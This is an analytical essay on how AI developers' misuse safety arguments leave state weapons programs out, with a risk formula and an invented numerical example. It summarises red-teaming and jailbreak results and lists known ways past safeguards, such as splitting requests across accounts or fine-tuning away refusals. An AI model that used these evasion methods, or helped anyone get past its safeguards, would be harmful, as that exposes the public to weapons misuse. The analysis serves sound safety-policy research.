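# AI misuse safety arguments that leave out state attackers, and the risk that remains

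## What a misuse safety argument claims and which attackers it leaves out

A misuse safety argument is a developer's case that an AI model is safe enough to release because it would not give too much help to people who want to do serious harm. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, as when someone asks a chatbot how to make nerve gas or a gang has a coding model search a hospital's network for weak points. The term excludes accidents and harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Most published arguments concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

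Developers rely on safeguards to stop deployed models from helping with harm. They train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate models that read the conversation as it happens and cut off dangerous answers), ban accounts, and keep less restricted versions for vetted customers. A safety argument is a reasoned claim, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low, and a safety case is its formal written form. OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

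Developers cannot test their safeguards against everyone, so they build a misuse safety argument with an attacker class in mind, meaning a group of possible attackers defined by skill, resources or backing. Examples include novices with a science degree and state programs, which are the weapons, intelligence or cyber efforts that governments run or fund. An attacker is covered if the developer claims its safeguards withstand them, and excluded if the argument includes no claim about them, whether or not the developer acknowledges the omission.

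Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, or the harm done, over what the attacker could manage without it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives an example in its *Risk Report* (2026). It gave participants two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a rubric. Participants who had the internet but no Claude model scored 25%, while those who had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Every participant still made critical errors. The result holds for the kind of people who took part. A trained weapons scientist would start from a higher score and might gain less, or might gain on steps that a beginner never reaches.

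Total risk is the expected harm from all attackers, with or without help from the model. Added risk is the part that exists only because the model is available, and residual risk is the added risk that remains after safeguards. Some residual risk comes from attackers the argument covers. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known jailbreak (a prompting technique that gets past the safeguards) to be available on no more than one day in five to ten. A novice who gets answers on such a day adds to the residual risk. A state program that gets answers by a route Anthropic made no claim about also adds to it, but the argument includes no estimate of that part.

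### Stated, silent and partial exclusions

A developer makes a stated exclusion when it names an attacker and declares that attacker out of scope. A silent exclusion occurs when the thresholds, assumptions or tests behind an argument fit only some attackers and the developer does not mention the rest. A partial exclusion leaves out part of a class of attackers. For example, a developer might cover state hackers who use common methods but leave out those who develop new ones. Stated exclusions are easy to find, but to find a silent one, a reader has to pick an attacker the document never mentions and ask which evidence would apply to that attacker.

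Anthropic's papers for the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 contain examples of each. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised stronger protections for any model that reached a set capability threshold. It applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections because it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard covers what users can get out of the running model. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers theft of the model's weights, its trained parameters. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines without any classifier.

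The wording of the capability threshold already leaves out some attackers. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with only "basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model that could save a government laboratory a year of work but do little for a graduate student would stay below this threshold and would not trigger ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a higher threshold for models that substantially help moderately resourced state programs, and the company determined that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4 protections. On the deployment side, Anthropic therefore addressed states through a finding about the model's capabilities, while its claims about safeguards concerned other attackers.

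A threat model, the developer's account of who would attack and how, can further limit which attackers the argument covers. In the safeguards report, Anthropic assumed non-experts who need help over "weeks if not months", with dozens of questions, and it "provisionally excluded" from its primary analysis any threat without such sustained contact. Under this assumption, a jailbreak that works for two days is a minor problem, and the main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a field and leaves the quality of the answers largely intact. A professional team, though, might be stuck at a single step and want one good answer. Anthropic conceded that its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough or where attackers pursue approaches to CBRN weapons other than those it had focused on. It added that its classifiers are also meant to block short requests,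 and that most jailbreaks make the answers worse.

Evidence that the safeguards hold comes largely from red-teaming, in which developers invite people to try to break them. For a public challenge on an earlier version of its classifiers, Anthropic set eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and they needed an estimated minimum of 33 hours and an average of 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers with most of the detail an unguarded model would give.

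Those results are good against a hobbyist, but fifty hours is little more than a working week, and a state program could assign a team for a year. Anthropic argues that attackers who look for their own jailbreak would have to find it well before everyone else does, including the testers it offered up to $26,000 for finding one. That is reasonable for someone working alone, but none of the red-teaming results shows whether it holds for an organisation with a large staff that keeps the jailbreaks it finds secret. The Deployment Standard required red-teaming against attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" and set no number of hours.

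These choices rest on how Anthropic read the standard, which required it to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. The company held that nobody could yet quantify the risk with confidence. It took the phrase to require significant obstacles on the most salient and likely paths by which AI could help individuals obtain such weapons. It considered a stricter reading that would require guarding against every path, however unlikely, but rejected it because the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

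### Theft of the weights and use of the model

The May 2025 papers formally exclude states only from their claims about theft. It is easy to extend that exclusion to use of the deployed model, and Anthropic came close to doing so when it announced the release, describing ASL-3 as a defence against "both deployment and security threats, suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers". The table separates the passages.

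| Passage | Theft or use | Position of state attackers | Kind of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Security Standard, May 2025 | Theft | Out if they target Anthropic specifically; in if they use broad, non-targeted methods | Stated, partial |
| Anthropic, Deployment Standard, May 2025 | Use | No mention | Silent |
| Anthropic, announcement, May 2025 | Both | Out by implication | Silent |
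| Anthropic, definition of ASL-3, February 2026 | Both | Out if they target Anthropic specifically | Stated, partial |
| Anthropic, section on weight security, February 2026 | Theft | Out if they have means such as new zero-day attack chains | Stated |

In the Security Standard, Anthropic excluded "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us", for example through novel attack chains or a compromised insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can build attacks on zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that process the weights, were excluded too. State programs that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" stayed in scope, along with terrorists, criminal groups and corporate spies. A government that sends the same phishing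 email to a thousand technology firms is therefore in scope, unless it designs an attack specifically for Anthropic's systems. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic was less careful and listed "nation-state attackers" as out of scope without that qualification, while keeping undifferentiated attacks by state-sponsored groups in scope.

By February 2026 the exclusion also covered misuse. In an appendix to the Risk Report, Anthropic restated the two aims of ASL-3, robustness to persistent misuse and protection against theft, and placed state programs that target the company, state-level groups and sophisticated insiders "explicitly out of scope" for both. The wording fits theft much better than misuse, because a program that targets the company with a novel attack chain is trying to break in. The text doesn't make clear whether an intelligence officer who opens an ordinary account under a false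 name and asks about growing a pathogen is also targeting Anthropic.

Anthropic's reason for leaving out state attackers also changed. In May 2025 it excluded targeted state programs because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm", a claim about uplift that a test could refute. The Risk Report's section on weight security says instead that stopping such attackers takes "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The excluded risk is small if the model gives a state no uplift, but it could be of any size if the only reason for the exclusion is that Anthropic cannot keep the state out yet.

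### Known and novel weapons in the Risk Report

For weapons that already exist, Anthropic's main worry in the Risk Report is still a novice with a publicly known jailbreak. The report also lists other ways to get lasting help, all of which Anthropic considers less likely. Attackers might find their own jailbreak or buy one, abuse a trusted customer's exemption from the classifiers, steal the weights, or use a copy that someone else stole and spread. They might also ask about harmless-looking topics that add up to something worse. Anthropic withheld one further variant from publication.

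None of the published variants is tied to an attacker class, and several look different if the attacker is a state. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them too, not counting US government staff with security clearances. Anthropic vets these customers, looks for leaked access keys and rates abuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible". But stealing a key or placing an employee is ordinary work for an intelligence service. The company has become slightly more cautious in its claims about theft of the weights. In 2025 it called this very challenging for "the vast majority of attackers", and in 2026 for "the majority".

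A thief could also spread an unguarded copy of the model. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, partly because it would expect to notice the copy and act. If it did happen, a state, which the argument excludes, would have given the model to the novices whom the argument covers, and the classifiers would no longer protect against them.

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which its later documents label CB-1 and CB-2. Each threshold has a standard that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry.

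A model reaches CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. The developer should then show convincingly that neither the product nor stolen weights would make "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely to cause such harm. Anthropic thought its ASL-3 models might have reached CB-1, and concluded that the company had met this standard.

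CB-2 concerns novel weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. The attackers include "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", so the standard is higher. Even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably, and security should be roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. This time Anthropic does consider state programs. It writes that it is focused on "moderately well-resourced programs", notes that international agreements prohibit them, and cites a US State Department report for credible evidence that secret ones are operating.

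Anthropic's conclusion about state programs, however, rests on its models' limited capability rather than on safeguards. It rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty, because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not give such programs substantial help. It had not extended its classifiers to all the relevant uses, and it was unsure whether any way of making the risk very low would pass a cost-benefit test, given how much legitimate biology work the classifiers might block. Once its models could help state programs substantially, Anthropic would need safeguards it had not yet built.

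Neither of Anthropic's two threat models covers a state program that wants help with a known agent. The one for known weapons covers individuals or small groups with limited resources, and the one for novel weapons covers stronger attackers. Neither addresses the uplift question of whether such a program needs any help.

### The attackers in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, by which OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical capabilities open new routes that have no ready precedent. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with High capabilities, and also during development if the model has Critical capabilities.

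In biology and chemistry, OpenAI classes a model as High if it gives meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to "novice" actors who want to create known threats. OpenAI lists terrorism by non-state actors as the associated harm. It classes a model as Critical if the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human involved. The Critical level covers state programs without naming them, because government scientists are experts. The High level leaves state programs out, much as Anthropic's May 2025 threshold does, and OpenAI does not mention the omission there.

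Before it applies any threshold, OpenAI also limits the categories of risk it tracks to those that are "net new", meaning that the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021 at that scale, at that cost or "by that threat actor". A government that could already make nerve agents in 2021 creates no net new risk when it makes the same agents with a model's help, unless the model lets it make them more cheaply or in larger amounts. The capability tests are limited in a similar way, since OpenAI designs them to approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract.

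The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its CBRN threshold at uplift for actors with low to medium resources. This range extends above the novices in OpenAI's threshold and might include a small state program, but it leaves out large ones, again without stating the exclusion.

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't mention any class of attacker. High means the model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical means it can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI first applied the Critical rating in September 2026, to its model Astra, according to *Path to Astra*. It used the existing framework, although it had been rewriting that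 document the month before, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Thresholds of this type leave open whether states are covered. That has to be settled in the safeguards report that OpenAI prepares for a deployment, in which it commits to assessing the residual risk of severe harm. It is hard to tell in advance how strong an attacker the safeguards must withstand. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. This is fair of the main criteria, because the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI's own advisory group decides what is sufficient.

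OpenAI also accepts an argument from trust, namely that the people who get access will not use the model for severe harm. For example, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber Critical and released it in November 2026 to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The argument covers a state program only to the extent that the vetting would catch a company acting as its front.

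## How excluded attackers can make up most of the remaining risk

In the documents discussed so far, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a number for the risk from the attackers it leaves out. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could calculate the risk from the attackers it covers, and the same arithmetic can be applied to the rest. The paper presents a safety case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not cause more expected harm than a threshold T, which the developer might set in deaths or dollars a year.

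### From red-teaming to a threshold

The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a real attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers, including contractors and public bounty participants, then try to get these requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each red-teamer takes. The developer doesn't ban them during the exercise, but adds time to their recorded time for each ban they would have received. It determines how much to add by having a second red team try to get around the identity checks. It then combines the records into a curve of effort against answers obtained.

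That curve shows how hard the safeguards are to beat, but it doesn't estimate the harm they prevent. For that, the developer needs an uplift model, which here means a calculation of expected harm, not an AI model. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff helped write the paper, describes this link between red-teaming and risk as the paper's key contribution.

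Experts estimate the number of attempts a year (a), the expected damage from each success (D), and how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They also estimate p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after an attacker has spent time t on it. Expected harm is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the distribution of the time attackers put in, so the integral is simply their average chance of success. The developer works out R for a world without the assistant and again for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds:

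U = R(safeguarded assistant) − R(no assistant)

The printed formula for the world without the assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded assistant. This looks like a mistake, since the paper defines a separate curve for that case.

The calculation treats safeguards as a delay for the attacker. As a made-up example, suppose an attacker sends an unguarded assistant five requests a day and has a 1% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 40 days, reaching the same 1% chance takes 60 days, and anyone who would give up after a month never gets that far.

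The developer releases the assistant only if U is below T, and it keeps testing after release. If the estimate rises towards T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden release of a universal jailbreak. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to pass T, so a response within a month was fast enough. It took that long because they model attempts that last more than two weeks and may take months. They concede that the argument is hard to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

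All of these inputs describe novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The argument covers state programs only through a supporting claim, C1, that the assistant can pose risks of the relevant kind only by helping novices along one particular route. To support C1, the developer has to show that nobody else gets dangerous help. The only evidence listed for it is expert assessment of the results of dangerous capability tests. The red-teaming, uplift model and monitoring all support the claim about novices.

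In the full version of the safety case, C1 is the slightly weaker claim that no other route could push the risk above T, which leaves room for other routes to add some risk. If novices added 120 expected deaths a year and states added 100, each figure would be below a threshold of 200, but the total of 220 would exceed it. Another claim, that the safeguards will stay in place, rests partly on the judgement that nobody outside the company seems likely to be motivated and able to remove them. A state program that stole the weights could remove them.

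A developer can avoid proving C1 by defining the risk in its argument as risk from novices. The top claim then covers only novices, and the risk from everyone else remains unknown. AISI recommends that developers begin any evaluation of safeguards by stating the requirements the safeguards should satisfy, and a developer that names novices at this point at least makes it visible that it has excluded other attackers.

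### Added risk for each attacker class

With one average chance of success for each attacker class in place of the integral, the calculation becomes a formula that works for any attacker:

added risk = attempts a year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per success

The added risk of a release is the sum over all classes. Leaving out the subtraction gives the total risk. The term in brackets is the uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want developers to measure in tests with human users. A large uplift for an attacker who almost never tries may add less risk than a tiny uplift for one who tries often.

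*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) builds its estimates from similar parts, multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage. It estimates the effect of AI separately from a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI. This baseline can make a new release look more dangerous than it is, because some attackers could have used another company's model instead.

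A safety argument can credit safeguards with removing at most

(covered share of added risk) × (fraction blocked)

as a share of the added risk. Classifiers may well stop some state users too, but a developer that makes no claim about those users cannot count this in its favour. If covered attackers account for 55% of the added risk, the argument leaves 45% standing even if the safeguards block them perfectly.

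### An invented example

The inputs in this table are invented to show how the formula behaves. The safeguards block 90% of the added risk from small groups and organised groups. The developer makes no claim about states, so none of the added risk from them is counted as blocked. Risks are in expected deaths a year.

| Attacker class | Attempts a year | Success without the model | Success with the model | Deaths per success | Total risk before safeguards | Added risk | Residual risk |
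|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 |
| Organised groups | 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 100,000 | 400 | 300 | 30 |
| State programs | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All | | | | | 12,400 | 2,200 | 1,120 |

The model makes small groups ten times as likely to succeed and states only 10% more likely, yet it adds slightly more risk through states. A state attempts an attack only once in fifty years on average, but the model raises its success rate by five percentage points, and each success kills a million people. The model therefore adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a million deaths, a figure that nobody could check against a few years of experience.

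The safeguards prevent 1,080 expected deaths a year, which is 49% of the added risk and 9% of the total risk. The 9% figure is a poor measure of how well the safeguards work, because 10,200 of the 12,400 expected deaths would occur even if the developer never released the model, and no safeguard on the model could prevent those. The residual risk is 1,120 expected deaths a year, and states account for 89% of it.

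Suppose the developer has set the threshold T at 200. The argument passes if the developer leaves states out, because the residual risk it counts is then 120, but fails if it includes them, because the total is 1,120. The developer might reply that it meant the threshold only for small and organised groups. The argument would then pass, but only as a claim that the risk from those two classes is low.

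Better safeguards of the same kind would not fix the argument. If the developer blocked 99% of the covered risk, the residual would fall only from 1,120 to 1,012, and the states' share of it would rise to 99%. A high share for excluded attackers can therefore mean that the safeguards work well against everyone else. The amount of excluded risk matters more to the decision than its share, and here that amount is five times the threshold.

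The result reverses if the model raises a state's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.501 instead of 0.55 and all other inputs stay the same.

| | State success rises to 0.55 | State success rises to 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk before safeguards | 12,400 | 11,420 |
| States' share of total risk | 89% | 88% |
| Added risk | 2,200 | 1,220 |
| Residual risk | 1,120 | 140 |
| States' share of residual risk | 89% | 14% |
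| Result if states are excluded (T = 200) | Passes at 120 | Passes at 120 |
| Result if states are counted (T = 200) | Fails at 1,120 | Passes at 140 |

States cause almost nine-tenths of the total risk in both versions, so a developer can't judge from that share whether it may leave them out. That depends on state uplift. Evidence that governments have run the deadliest weapons programs is relevant to the number of attempts, the baseline chance of success and the deaths per success, but it doesn't show how much a model would change any of them.

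With these inputs, the argument still holds when states are included, as long as their chance of success rises by no more than 0.4 percentage points. An experiment could hardly detect a change that small. If half the teams succeed without the model, a trial would need about 245,000 teams with the model and as many without it to meet the usual statistical conventions. Evidence on state uplift has to come from other sources, such as which steps a program gets stuck on and whether a model helps with them.

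The formula also holds attempts and deaths per success fixed, and a model could change both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) from "volume uplift" (more attacks) and "target uplift" (the ability to go after larger or better-defended victims). In the invented example, 10% more state attempts at the old success rate would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, the same as the rise from 0.50 to 0.55. So a developer could show that its model leaves a state's chance of success unchanged and still miss a serious risk, if the model made such programs cheap enough that governments attempted them more often.

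### Published estimates and their assumptions

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the added risk of biological attacks by one class of attacker, "lone wolves". He defines these as individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He considered a hypothetical AI system that would enable another 10% of science and technology graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and would help attackers plan. He estimated that, without further mitigations, this system would increase expected deaths by 12,000 a year, from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% range around the higher figure was 1,200 to 305,000. A panel of six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) gave median estimates of 2,000 and 8,000.

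Righetti chose lone wolves partly because they are among the attackers least able to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. He left state programs for separate analysis and suggested treating his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from such a system. If safeguards prevented 90% of the deaths in his central estimate, 1,200 expected deaths a year from lone wolves would remain. States would then make up most of the remaining risk only if the system added more than 1,200 expected deaths a year through them. His report does not include an estimate for states.

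In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) judged the evidence on biological attacks too thin for a numerical estimate, but they did produce one for cyberattacks. They sorted attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals to nation-state operators, and estimated how much harm each tier would add if the public had access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The top two tiers cause $90 billion (18%) of the $500 billion in yearly baseline damage, but only about $0.25 billion (less than 0.5%) of the $67.9 billion that the model adds.

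The low figure supports leaving states out less strongly than it seems to, because it comes from an assumption. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model of this level does not materially help operations that require rare access, long-term stealth and strategic intent. For the top tiers, they counted only the extra attacks that the model makes possible, mostly failed attempts by less skilled newcomers, and left the success rate of established operators unchanged. They say that their inputs are their own guesses and that nobody should base release decisions on them without independent validation. Their measure of damage also leaves out intellectual property theft, so much of state espionage would add little to it.

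Their tables can be used to test a different assumption. If the model raised the success rate of established operators in the top two tiers by a tenth, the same relative gain as from 0.50 to 0.55, it would add another $9 billion a year in harm. These tiers would then cause about 12% of the added harm under public access.

The effect is much larger if the developer sells only to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues guess that vetting would cut exposure to 0.1% of its public-access level for the lowest tier, but only to 9% for the nation-state tier, because governments can pose as legitimate users. On their original figures, vetting reduces the added harm to $0.32 billion, and the top two tiers cause about 4% of that. With the extra $9 billion included, the remaining harm is about $0.86 billion, and the top two tiers cause about 64%. Both totals are below the paper's reference point of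 $1 billion a year, so on these guesses a developer could count state attackers and still pass.

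## The case for leaving state programs out

Developers who leave state programs out of their safety arguments argue that a commercial model adds little to what a government can already do. Anthropic gives its reasons in a few sentences spread across a policy table, footnotes and a changelog. The rest of the case comes from industry guidance and academic work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

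### The number of capable attackers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) bases its case for guarding against novices on the number of people who could do harm. A model that significantly helps people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use CBRN weapons "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset that increase.

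Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives a million more people the ability to build a weapon, and one in a million of them tries each year. That would add one attempt a year, by someone no intelligence service had reason to watch. The model can't add state attackers in the same way, because there are only about two hundred states, and a government that already runs a weapons program was a capable attacker before the model's release.

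Anthropic applied the same reasoning to its own staff. Until May 2025, its standard against theft of model weights explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It explained that its threat models for CBRN weapons involve many people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to give many people such access, and the few employees who could steal the weights don't change the risk much. This holds only if the thief keeps the copy, because an employee who posts the weights online gives an unguarded model to as many people as a jailbreak would.

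Deterrence is another reason to worry less about states. A government has territory, trade and leaders to lose, and other governments can threaten all of these if they trace an attack to it. A lone attacker who expects to die has much less to lose. Anthropic comes closest to this argument in its Risk Report, which says that a catastrophe with a novel weapon would require a well-resourced program to break international agreements, develop the weapon, and then release it. Anthropic finds each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. Deterrence could discourage a government from starting a program or using the weapon, but Anthropic also counts inadvertent release, which the threat of retaliation can't prevent.

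### What safeguards can stop and what a developer can show

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports in its guidance on mitigations that its members choose safeguards based partly on attackers' capabilities and partly on their own targets for residual risk. Among the known weaknesses it lists, attackers can get around refusals by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. Some classifiers miss a malicious task if the attacker splits it into harmless-looking parts or spreads it over several accounts. If an attacker can train the model further, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo its refusals.

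A novice could try some of the ways of getting around safeguards, but a government can pay a team to work on them for a year and open accounts through front companies. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic declines to guarantee even its safeguards against novices, because attackers continually adapt.

A developer that wanted to keep governments out would probably have to restrict everyone. Ben_N (2026) describes one such case in *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, while warning that the account was still incomplete. When the US government used its export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models, Anthropic had to restrict access for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell which users were not US persons. Ben_N argues against broad restrictions because they make society less resilient, hide what the best models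 can do and concentrate power. The post recommends starting with physical chokepoints, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, along with technical safeguards and early access for defenders.

Ben_N supports limited controls but doesn't share the view that states matter less. Asked by a commenter which attackers were most worrying in the near term, Ben_N named state programs, small motivated teams with laboratory access and perhaps compromised insiders. Ben_N also doubted that current models could enable a random person to cause a catastrophe, and called the whole answer the guess of a "relatively uninformed outsider". Chokepoints are weaker against a government, which can run its own DNA synthesis and license its own laboratories.

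A stronger argument for leaving state programs out is that doing so is more honest. Red-teaming by contractors and bounty hunters produces evidence about attackers who resemble them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* acknowledged that the company might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than its bug bounty and similar methods can simulate. If it claimed to be safe against everyone, it would be going beyond what it had tested. A developer that names the attackers it tested against shows readers where its evidence ends. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun a similar practice of writing down their main claims, the evidence for each and the critical assumptions.

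Developers deserve this credit only if they both state the exclusion and justify it. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company, when it assessed a model's capabilities, to make a compelling case that none of the threat models it had left unevaluated carried "a substantial amount of risk". To leave states out, the company therefore had to argue that the risk from them was small, even if it had no way to test against them.

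The claim that nobody can test against a state is also becoming harder to defend. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which it hoped would help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors". It reported reaching the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. Matching a few hundred bounty hunters doesn't prove that the classifiers would hold against a government, but Anthropic evidently doesn't think testing against state attackers is hopeless.

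### The marginal-risk framework

The academic form of the argument comes from the debate about open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed assessing such models by their marginal risk, or added risk. An earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had recommended two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia.

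The framework has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues did not design it specifically for state programs, but a developer that wants to leave them out could apply it as follows.

| Step in the framework | What the developer would have to show for a state program |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat model | Which kind of program, which weapon, and which task the model would help with |
| Analyse the existing risk | How likely the program is to succeed with its own staff and tools |
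| Analyse the existing defences | How well treaties, export controls, intelligence and the threat of retaliation work |
| Present evidence of the marginal risk | How much the model changes the program's chance of success, the harm or the number of attempts |
| Assess how hard the marginal risk is to defend against | Whether today's defences would still work against a program that uses the model |
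| State the uncertainty and assumptions | What the answer takes for granted, for example that the program could get similar help elsewhere |

Defenders of the exclusion have plenty of evidence about existing risk, because some governments have run weapons programs without AI. They have much less evidence about marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that there was too little research to characterise the marginal risk of open models for misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. They also found that earlier authors had disagreed partly because they had worked on different steps with different assumptions. Some of the dispute about states has the same cause, since someone who calls governments the main danger may be describing existing risk, while a developer that leaves them out is making a claim about marginal risk.

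Developers have since compared themselves with each other in the same way. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation.

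Anthropic's Risk Report distinguishes "marginal" risk, which its models add to the risk from other companies' models, from "absolute" risk, which would exist if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic believed its low risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons held on both measures. The distinction matters because a state program that can choose among five equally good models loses almost nothing if one company withdraws its model. Each of the five companies could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, even if the program depended on having one of their models.

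### Three premises and what would defeat them

The argument for leaving state programs out needs all three of these premises.

1. State uplift is small. A program with its own scientists, laboratories and money gains little from a commercial model, so an argument that leaves it out misses little of the added risk. Evidence that a model got such a program past a task on which it was stuck would defeat this premise. So would evidence that models make weapons programs cheap enough for more governments to start one.
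2. The classes can be told apart. States and the attackers covered by the argument are different people who use different routes, so a developer can assess one class without the other. The premise fails if many dangerous attackers belong to both classes, or if states hand jailbreaks, stolen weights or finished attack tools to groups that could not have obtained them alone.
3. Developers should judge a release by the risk it adds. Programs that would exist anyway are a matter for treaties and intelligence services, and refusing to release a model does not remove them. This premise is about how to decide, so no experiment can refute it. It would lose its appeal if many releases, each adding a little, together produced a risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

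"Small" in the first premise has to mean small in expected harm, so a developer can't establish the premise by showing that novices gain more than state programs do.

The premise that states are already capable is also more plausible for some governments than for others. It is false for a government with some money and a few recent graduates, which lacks the specialists that a large, long-established program has. Anthropic set its 2025 threshold for state programs with such governments in mind. A model would cross it by enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Anthropic's July 2026 policy describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists.

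Defenders can accept this and treat the exclusion as temporary. In the same policy, Anthropic recommends that developers' safety arguments cover stronger attackers as their models improve. A third standard, in addition to those for known and novel weapons, applies to models that can automate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For these models, the safety argument should cover every user, "including those backed by top-tier states". Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

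When only added risk counts, whether state uplift is small depends on the baseline. If a developer compares each release with the one before, a release in the invented example could raise a state's chance of success by up to 0.4 percentage points and still pass. Ten releases at that limit would raise it by four points in total, adding 800 expected deaths a year, even though each one passed.

For its threshold on novices, Anthropic uses a fixed baseline. It compares full access to the model with the online resources of 2023 to see how much risk the current generation of models creates. A state program's measured gain from a new model is also larger against the tools it had in 2023 than against a rival's model from last month. A developer that used the 2023 baseline for novices and last month's models for states would make state uplift look small through its choice of baseline.

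### Whether "small" is only an assumption

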